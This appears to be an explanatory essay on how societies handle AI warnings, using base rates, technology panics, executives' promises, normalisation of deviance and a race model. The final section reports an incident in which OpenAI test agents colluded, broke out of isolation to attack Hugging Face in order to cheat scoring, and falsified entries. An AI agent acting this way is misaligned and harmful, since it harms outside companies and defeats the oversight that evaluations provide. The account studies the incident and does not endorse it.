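Someone writing a book about late action draws on the 28 disasters, where every warning was right, while a critic of regulation draws on the 18 false alarms, where every warning was wrong. Hardly anyone writes about the 142 scares that came to nothing. Of all 200 warnings, 40 were right, or 20 percent. At that rate, a precaution that would prevent 100 units of harm if the warning is right is worth taking if it does 1 unit of harm itself, but not if it does 50. People who relied on the first book would take the precaution even when it does 50 units of harm,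 and people who relied on the critic would reject it even when it does 1.

To fill in the real table, researchers would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Even then, the 12 successes would be hard to tell from the 18 false alarms, because no harm appears in either case. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, as a possible false alarm. Little went wrong that day, but programmers had spent years fixing the fault. An average would be only a starting point for judging AI, since some warnings rest on much better evidence than others.

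### Panics over new technology

People also tend to have similar fears about new technologies, however dangerous the technologies are. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) finds similar fears about novels, comics, television, video games and social media.

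She describes a cycle in which adults become alarmed about a technology that children have started using, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they have much to offer, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

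This is a good reason to be wary of alarm about AI, especially when it concerns children's leisure. But Orben does not show that the earlier fears were false. By her account, research never resolved them, and people turned to the next technology. Worries about superintelligence also differ from the panics she describes, in which critics usually fear for others, such as children, and assume they are immune themselves. Hubinger and Coxon fear for everyone, and they have worked on the technology that alarms them.

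Orben does not think societies can safely wait for proof either. She considers the precautionary principle too extreme, but draws on David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has usually grown too dependent on it to change it easily. She accepts that policy on new technology may always be something of a gamble.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

Ozone and recombinant DNA had several advantages that leaded petrol and asbestos lacked for decades. AI shares some of them:

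| Condition | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few organisations could halt the risky activity | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, for the most advanced models |
| People could keep most of the benefits | Yes, with substitutes | Yes, with precautions | Unclear |
| Outsiders could measure the danger | Yes | Partly | Only partly |
| Those who had to stop could afford to | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
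| Someone could put pressure on holdouts | Yes, through trade | Yes, through funding | Perhaps, through advanced chips |

British scientists could measure Antarctic ozone without asking DuPont, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models. Stopping would also be more expensive for an AI company than it was for Berg's colleagues, who gave up certain experiments for a few months and could do other work in the meantime. An AI company that stopped for seven months might lose its customers to a rival, unless its rivals stopped too.

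The lack of a substitute may be the greatest difficulty. A refrigerator can work without CFCs, but the general ability that makes advanced AI dangerous is also what companies are trying to sell. Narrower systems could do some of the same jobs, such as predicting protein structures, without that general ability. DuPont's history gives reason to doubt companies that say nothing safer would work, since it invested heavily in alternatives only when the law was about to force its old product off the market. But DuPont had known since 1976 which chemical might replace its own, and AI developers have not yet identified a safe replacement for superintelligence.

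## How do promises of miracle and progress shape what the public believes about AI?

The developers of superintelligence have no safer substitute to offer, so they have to persuade people that its benefits justify its dangers. Sellers of radium tonics and leaded petrol did this by miracle framing, which means describing a technology as a wonder or a necessary step of progress so that its harms seem minor, temporary or ungrateful to mention. The heads of AI companies make even larger promises, though they also talk about the dangers far more than the leaded petrol company Ethyl did. Polls suggest that most Americans remain unconvinced, but the promises also reach investors, engineers and governments, who have more say over what gets built.

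### How a promise attracts money and allies

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about technology affect the present, whether or not they come true. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, and illustrated this with the worldwide race for high-definition television. Once enough people expect a technology, a company that ignores it seems to be falling behind. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) describes the result as pulling the future into the present, because people who believe in a future invest in it.

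*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) follows one such promise, the transplanting of pig organs into people. Doctors had almost given up on the idea until new genetic techniques revived it around 1990. A leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A large drug company invested, partly because patients would need anti-rejection drugs, and kidney patients' groups pressed for faster progress. The promise even influenced who sat on the regulator's committee, which had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because everyone expected whole organs rather than cells for treating the brain. The immune system then proved much harder to overcome than people had hoped, and many turned their hopes to stem cells.

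The promise had produced companies, a committee and a patients' campaign, but no treatment. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before a product exists, while investors and patients bear most of the loss if it fails. They also suggest that researchers tend to be less certain than those who hope to use the results. A scientist who runs a company can be cautious in the laboratory and confident when raising money. Their evidence is a small set of interviews, in which people may have remembered their old enthusiasm as more naive than it was.

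In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that spending on data centres already accounts for a substantial part of US economic growth. He attributes this more to investors' expectations that AI will bring growth later than to AI's productivity gains so far. Those expectations have therefore already contributed to growth. Amodei worries that this ties the government's interests to the industry's. He already sees the effects in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for extreme policies against regulating AI.

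Unlike pig organs, AI already works well enough for people to pay for it. Some promises about AI have also come true on time. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Joly and Le Renard (2021) note that such promises can take decades to fulfil, which tempts people to oversell them and leads to disappointment. Disappointment could also discredit warnings about AI, since many of them rest on the same forecasts of rapid progress.

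### Progress as a national project

A promise lasts longer when a state adopts it. Sociologists use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of a desirable future that depends on science and technology and that institutions have built into their laws, budgets and public statements.

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The main idea in the United States was "containment", with the government presenting itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control. In South Korea it was "atoms for development", with reactors helping to build a modern nation. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these ideas led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. South Korea also had little fuel of its own, and so more reason to keep its reactors, which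 makes it hard to separate the effect of the ideas from that of circumstances. Still, the comparison suggests that people interpret an accident partly through what they already believe the technology is for.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach examined the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found them strikingly similar. All four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and appealed to national achievements and foreign competition. A government that calls AI inevitable can present its own plan as the only sensible response.

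### What Altman promises

The singularity is an imagined point when technology advances too fast for people to foresee what comes next. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declares that "the takeoff has started" but that living through it will probably feel manageable. He writes that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that by 2035 they may go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. According to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), nearly 600,000 people read the essay, and its thesis seems to be that AI is "all upside".

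Altman also acknowledges AI's potential harms. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and warns that a small fault in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do a great deal of harm. He gives social media feeds as an example of AI that already works against people's long-term interests. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being concentrated in any one person, company or country.

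However, he spends little time on any of this. He follows the lost jobs immediately with "but on the other hand" and the consolation that a much richer world could consider new policies, without naming the policies or saying who would pay for them. He says abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else they want, provided they also have good governance, a condition he puts in brackets. He also does not say what should happen if the takeoff he describes outpaces work on alignment.

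Altman's best-known line is that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that people expect. He offers this as reassurance, but it also describes how a society could fail to notice a danger. He observes that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If AI's ability doubled every year, it would always be twice what it was a year earlier, so the tenth doubling would feel much like the first, although ability would have risen to 1,024 times its starting level. People could not tell from this experience that they had passed a dangerous point.

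In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people have got used to AI. He thinks they are busy, pick up a few easy uses and ignore the rest. If he is right, their calm is even weaker evidence that society is adapting, because they do not know what there is to adapt to.

Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" essay may have been an attempt to calm people who were already worried. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* connects it with a Pew Research Center survey in which 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Altman's reassurance could serve his company's interests and still be right. The article has some sympathy with his view, since important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity.

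Altman promises "intelligence too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the same promise about electricity in 1954, but electricity companies still meter it.

### What Amodei promises

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by explaining why he usually avoids writing about AI's benefits. AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, and he thinks spending too much time promoting your own interests is "bad for your soul". He then imagines everything going right with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of its arrival.

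Amodei gives reasons that readers can check. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of ingenuity, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One weakness is that he reasons from ideas that worked. Biologists have also had many clever ideas that failed in the laboratory, and more ingenuity would produce more of those too.

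He acknowledges limits on what AI can do. Cells grow at their own speed, clinical trials take years, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and even a superintelligence would lack data that nobody had collected. He is much less confident outside biology. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the current economic system no longer makes sense. He mentions a universal basic income among the possible replacements, but admits that all of them have many problems.

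Amodei's boldest figure is for poor countries. In his "dream scenario", they grow by 20 percent a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's roughly $13,000. Amodei says this would not happen by default.

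Amodei comes closest to miracle framing when he discusses people who refuse AI, which he calls the "opt-out problem" and compares to the anti-vaccine movement. He fears that the people least able to make good decisions will reject tools that could help them decide better. He opposes forcing anyone to use AI and hopes that better scientific understanding will help. But this view largely overlooks people who understand the technology well and still decline it, perhaps because they distrust its owners or do not want to depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment would give these people a respectable reason to decline.

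Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* as a sequel about the risks, including biological terrorism, dictatorship, mass unemployment and AI that escapes control. Someone who read only one of the two essays would get a badly distorted idea of what he thinks.

### Inevitability, rivals, patience and cures

Altman and Amodei make several arguments that governments and other companies repeat. These arguments persuade people partly because each contains some truth.

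Amodei writes in the sequel that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such claims depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

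Fisher and Severini also point out that a belief in inevitable transformation creates pressure to get there first. An invented example shows how this belief could help bring the transformation about. Suppose that each AI company would lose 10 units by stopping, but would avoid a harm of 100 units if all its rivals stopped too. A company should then stop if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will stop is above 10 percent. If every company puts that chance at 20 percent, they all stop. If speeches about inevitability lower it to 5 percent, they all continue, although the technology hasn't changed.

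Even if a technology is inevitable, people can still affect when it arrives. Amodei himself thinks that withholding advanced chips could delay authoritarian countries by a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. If a society needs six years to respond to a danger but has only four, a three-year delay would give it enough time.

People who oppose slowing down AI usually point to a foreign rival. Amodei writes that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones "would simply keep going". The US government called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. A determined rival would reduce the benefit of stopping alone. But a government that treats the race as a reason not to negotiate can learn little about whether its rival would accept a joint agreement.

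Altman treats job losses as a temporary drawback of AI. He expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. Amodei rejects this comparison. He argues that farmers could move to factory work because the machines that replaced them could not do it, whereas AI will also be good at many of the new jobs. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The two men sell similar products and have access to similar evidence, so their disagreement is a good reason not to treat either forecast as settled.

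The promise of cures is the hardest to argue with, because nobody wants to delay a treatment for cancer. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle spoke about cancer vaccines designed with AI. In a blog post that September, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might allow AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that nobody would want to choose between them, "so let's go build". This presents a question about how much electricity AI should use as a choice between patients and schoolchildren. It is a good argument for building whatever medical research needs, but it doesn't show that medical research needs superintelligence or that the computers will mostly be used for it.

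Voters also see political campaigns funded by the AI industry, on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

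Amodei partly blames people who warned about AI for the political turn against regulation. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible used quasi-religious language and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, which made a backlash certain. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, blames coordinated economic interests instead. Amodei's own essay gives that explanation some support, since he writes that AI is such a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that societies struggle to put any restraint on it.

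### Is talk of doom also promotion?

Some critics think warnings sell AI as effectively as promises do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". O'Sullivan argues that company heads who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, which helps them justify enormous investment and makes ordinary regulation seem trivial. Meanwhile, the public hears less about the people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm.

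O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. The board had a duty to put the company's mission first. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies put aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit.

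Warnings about AI can bring publicity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which announced Amodei's essay on the risks, also reported that Anthropic's new tools were the talk of Silicon Valley. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, described the essay as partly marketing, though not insincere. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

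The critics also disagree about what the warnings are supposed to achieve. O'Sullivan thinks companies want minimal regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of wanting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thinks the warnings protect large companies from competition and privacy law. Self-interest is difficult to test as an explanation if it can account for companies wanting either more regulation or less. When California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition fits O'Sullivan's view that companies abandon their warnings when these become expensive. It also shows that the warnings can threaten the companies' interests once legislators take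 them seriously.

Many people who warn about AI have had nothing to sell, and some, like Coxon, have given up jobs to do it. O'Sullivan replies that their warnings spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for research and placed people in government. That may explain why the warnings became influential, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, and O'Sullivan accepts that the warnings have some merit.

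He argues more convincingly that, since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far away for them to be held to account. Recent forecasts fit this pattern less well, because the date experts give in Grace and colleagues' surveys has come closer instead of receding.

El Louadi's technical case has weakened since November 2025, when he wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion and that people had supplied every major new idea in AI. A year later, OpenAI's staff said their coding agent had contributed to key insights. Nobody has shown that AI can improve itself indefinitely without people, but sceptics can no longer argue that there have been no early steps in that direction.

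Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), writing in *AI and Ethics*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results in two large databases. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support. Some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, which nobody knows how to test, and one predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered who owns the computers or what people might do to prevent a disaster. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions it would require.

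That is good advice, and it would improve the warnings too. But Bareis and colleagues searched only for papers published by September 2024, and they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. They also claim that the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policy. This is less convincing, because Andreessen dismisses people who fear AI as naive or self-interested, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

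### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, which is plausible because people can follow only so many problems at once. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

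These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so one fear must displace another. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, since participants saw only a few headlines. They also don't cover the institutions that most concern O'Sullivan. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so they might neglect present harms even if the public does not.

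O'Sullivan's evidence on institutions is mixed. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strongest demands on developers of the most powerful models, and Britain's creation of a taskforce to study extreme risks. But he acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, including its provisions on civil rights and workers. By then, people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination were both losing the same political fight.

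### Has the public been persuaded?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, even though they live closer than anyone to the companies that make these promises. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), reached the conclusion in its title. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

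These poll answers are easy to overinterpret. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and someone who sees a 1 percent chance of it could both answer "somewhat concerned". People who want slower progress may still care more about prices or healthcare when they vote. In January 2026 Amodei observed that the public seemed very concerned about AI's risks but that this concern had not yet changed policy. The polls could still help correct pluralistic ignorance, because people who worry privately can learn from them that most others worry too.

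Attitudes also differ by region. Ipsos found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Bareis and Katzenbach found much the same promises in the official strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, so national visions of progress, such as South Korea's for nuclear power, are unlikely to explain the difference alone. People may be more hopeful where recent technological change has coincided with rising incomes. Sampling may also contribute, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer and better educated than their neighbours.

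The promises have not necessarily failed. Even if all 600,000 readers of Altman's essay were American adults, they would make up only about one in 450 American adults. But a few hundred investors and officials can do more for a data centre than millions of approving citizens. People also use technologies they distrust. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still use it because everyone else at work does. Amodei remarks that complaining about modern technology is popular, but that most people eventually adopt it when they can choose individually. The technologies that do get held back, such as nuclear power, are usually subject to collective political decisions.

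### Telling honest optimism from managed perception

It is hard to judge whether an optimist is sincere, and sincerity would not make the forecast true. It is more useful to ask what the optimist does about the harms. Does anyone measure them, publish the results and take responsibility for reducing them? Midgley's assurances about leaded petrol failed this test at the first question. Altman and Amodei do better, to different degrees:

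| Harm | Measured? | Published? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs, in Altman's essay | No | No | Nobody named |
| Use of electricity, in Altman's essay | Yes, per query | An average, without the method or the total | Nobody named |
| Lost jobs, in Amodei's sequel | Partly, through data on how customers use Claude | Yes, in Anthropic's Economic Index | Partly companies and rich individuals, but mainly governments |

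The electricity figure shows why publishing a number is not enough. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. The ten gigawatts he wrote about three months later would supply 240 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for about 700 billion such queries, or more than 80 for every person on Earth. Presumably, most of that electricity would go to other uses, such as training new models or running agents for hours. The per-query figure may therefore be accurate but of little use for judging how much electricity AI will need.

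Amodei's data have a similar gap. Anthropic can see which tasks people give Claude and whether they work with it or hand the task over completely, but not whether an employer later decides not to hire anyone. A government would need to combine the company's data with employment records. Someone outside the company should also choose what to measure, because otherwise a company could pass the test by carefully measuring a harm that was never serious.

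People who warn about AI should have to meet a similar standard and say what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Amodei accepts this, writing that the search for evidence of danger has to be honest enough to turn up evidence that there is none.

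## Do early AI accidents lead to action, or do people get used to them?

Promises and warnings about AI are hard to check in advance, but investigators can examine an accident. Some people who fear superintelligence therefore hope for a warning shot, an accident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but small enough to survive. Others fear that if no catastrophe follows the first accident, people will take each new one more calmly, until accidents seem a normal part of the technology.

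The history of leaded petrol supports both views. Workers' deaths at a Standard Oil plant in 1924 led to a ban in New York and a pause in sales, but the fuel was soon back on the market and stayed there for decades.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its safety rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

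The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was never supposed to damage these rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had eroded one. Vaughan describes a sequence that they and their managers repeated over the following years:

1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They officially recorded it as a risk.
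3. They studied how much damage a ring could take and still seal the joint.
4. They concluded that the damage was within a safe margin, and managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

When engineers next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. They now treated some erosion as normal and only had to explain damage beyond that. Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen. Vaughan thinks managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of proper reviews had led them to that conclusion. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

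The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against it because the forecast was below freezing and cold rubber might not seal. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but after so many successful flights they had to show that it was dangerous. They could not, partly because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found that rings had suffered damage on only three of 20 flights at 66 °F (19 °C) or above, but on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or below.

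The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 25 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would be (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 percent. If it were 1 in 100, the probability would be about 79 percent. NASA's record favoured the lower risk over the higher by only about two to one.

### Do AI companies drift in the same way?

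Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers work under the conditions that led to Challenger. They also draw on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
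| Pressure to deliver | NASA's launch had already slipped several times | Companies race each other, and so do governments |
| Past success as proof of safety | Each safe shuttle flight made the next easier to approve | Each model released without catastrophe sets the standard for the next |
| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams and product teams work apart, with different incentives |
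| Overseers who lose their independence | Boeing employees did much of the government's safety certification | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example of small steps adding up. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software to correct the resulting change in handling. The software was meant to act only in rare situations, but Boeing gradually gave it more control and let it depend on a single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. In both crashes, the sensor data were wrong, the software kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

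For AI, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned in protest, companies that revised their own safety policies, and models that did well on tests but behaved in worrying ways the tests did not cover. They admit that this also fits companies that are learning as they go, and write that "consistency is not proof". To tell the difference, they suggest that a company that is learning would change its rules when it gets new safety information, and mostly tighten them, while one that is drifting would loosen them when a competitor gets ahead.

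The comparison has other weaknesses. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, which can show how drift leads to catastrophe but not how often. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. Yet most airlines and railways go for years without a disaster, so drift seems to be common and usually survivable. Drift is also harder to prove, and easier to miss, when there is no clear rule to depart from. NASA had a written requirement for its seals, but AI developers have few settled standards, and whatever they do tends to become the standard.

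AI companies are also much more open about the risks of their products than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the pressures stay the same. They may be right, but they concede that their claim is hard to verify.

### How organisations respond to AI incidents

Most AI accidents are far smaller than a plane crash. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations reportedly responded to them, using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, all public collections, with one news article for each entry. An AI model listed the responses described in each article, then sorted them into 32 types under eight headings. Four headings came from an earlier list of precautions: governance, technical security, operations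 and transparency. The researchers added the other four after reading the reported responses: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and avoidance and denial.

Of the 6,893 entries the model could classify, 2,250 (about a third) mentioned an investigation. Avoidance or denial appeared in only 288 entries (4 percent) and made up 1.2 percent of all labels. At first sight, organisations seem to respond to accidents and rarely deny them.

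The true share of avoidance and denial is probably higher than the 3 percent recorded. A company that says nothing rarely gets an article written about its silence, and the researchers' rules count a company that fights a claim in court under litigation rather than denial. The model also found no response in 2,803 other entries. Some of these were not about AI incidents, but others may have concerned companies that kept quiet. If all 2,803 did, avoidance and denial would appear in about 32 percent of all entries. The real figure is presumably between 3 and 32 percent, but the study cannot narrow it down.

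A company can also deny wrongdoing and still act after an accident. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT after a fault exposed users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the problems and then resumed the service, but said it believed it had complied with the law all along.

Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies kept their promises or whether these did any good. They used a single article per entry, usually the first, so they would miss a company that apologised and later dropped its reforms. Their 288 labels are therefore good evidence that some organisations publicly deny harm, but not that the others take it seriously. Because they pooled incidents from many years, their totals also cannot show whether people had become used to accidents.

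### Why a warning may not slow a race

A developer can take an accident seriously and still see a reason to carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why with a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Suppose that the winner spends *I* to deploy it and gains *V* if it is safe, which has probability *p*. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. In the simplest version, the loser of the race gains nothing. Their expected results are:

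leading = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

following = −(1 − *p*)*D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

leading − following = *pV* − *I*

Both rivals would suffer the disaster whoever goes first, so leading is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

If *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *D* = 1,000, the leader can expect −130 and the follower −200. Each rival therefore prefers to lead, though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If a warning shot then convinces them that a disaster would be twice as bad, the leader can expect −330 and the follower −400. Leading is still better by 70, so each rival still prefers to lead.

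Tan's "suicide region" is the range of *V* in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, leading beats following once *V* exceeds *I*/*p*, or 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, or 262.5. A worse disaster raises the second threshold but not the first, so the range widens.

All this depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway, and just as riskily. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that does not strike first can normally expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back.

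The result changes if waiting might persuade the rival to wait too. Let *q* be the probability that it does. Waiting then leads to disaster only if the rival deploys, and the comparison becomes:

leading − waiting = *pV* − *I* − *q*(1 − *p*)*D*

The risk of disaster now affects the decision again. With the numbers above, waiting is better once *q* exceeds 35 percent. If a warning shot doubles the expected loss from a disaster, the threshold falls to 17.5 percent. A frightening accident could therefore matter a great deal when rivals partly trust each other, but not when each is certain that the other will never stop. Waiting can also be better if the rival would use the extra time to make its AGI safer. If that raised the chance of safety to 90 percent, the follower's expected loss would be 100, less than the leader's 130.

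Distrust has the opposite effect. Suppose each side believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, but its rival's only 70 percent. Leading is then better by 170, and making a disaster twice as bad raises this to 270. The warning shot would speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to stop the other from getting AGI first. Developers make this argument when they say they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

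Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize or by penalising only whoever deploys an unsafe system. The penalty money would have to be set aside beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global disaster. In the example, a penalty above 350 would make waiting the better choice.

Real races have more than two competitors, and so far the lead has been worth much less than total dominance, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied within days of each other in November. Smaller accidents also hurt the company responsible far more than its rivals, through lawsuits, lost customers and delays. Tan's argument therefore applies better to a catastrophe that would hit everyone than to the kind of accident that has happened.

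### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone on a security puzzle, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

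No human had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they kept trying. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the hacking, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers.

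Hugging Face had thought the agents were after the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were looking for information about the scoring so that they could cheat it. Hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company needlessly, because OpenAI's version of the software did not make the check they were trying to get round.

Some agents declined to join, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". Others noted that the attack was probably outside their task and took part anyway. Agents had falsified entries, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The agents were targeting the scoring software, but human investigators read the same transcripts.

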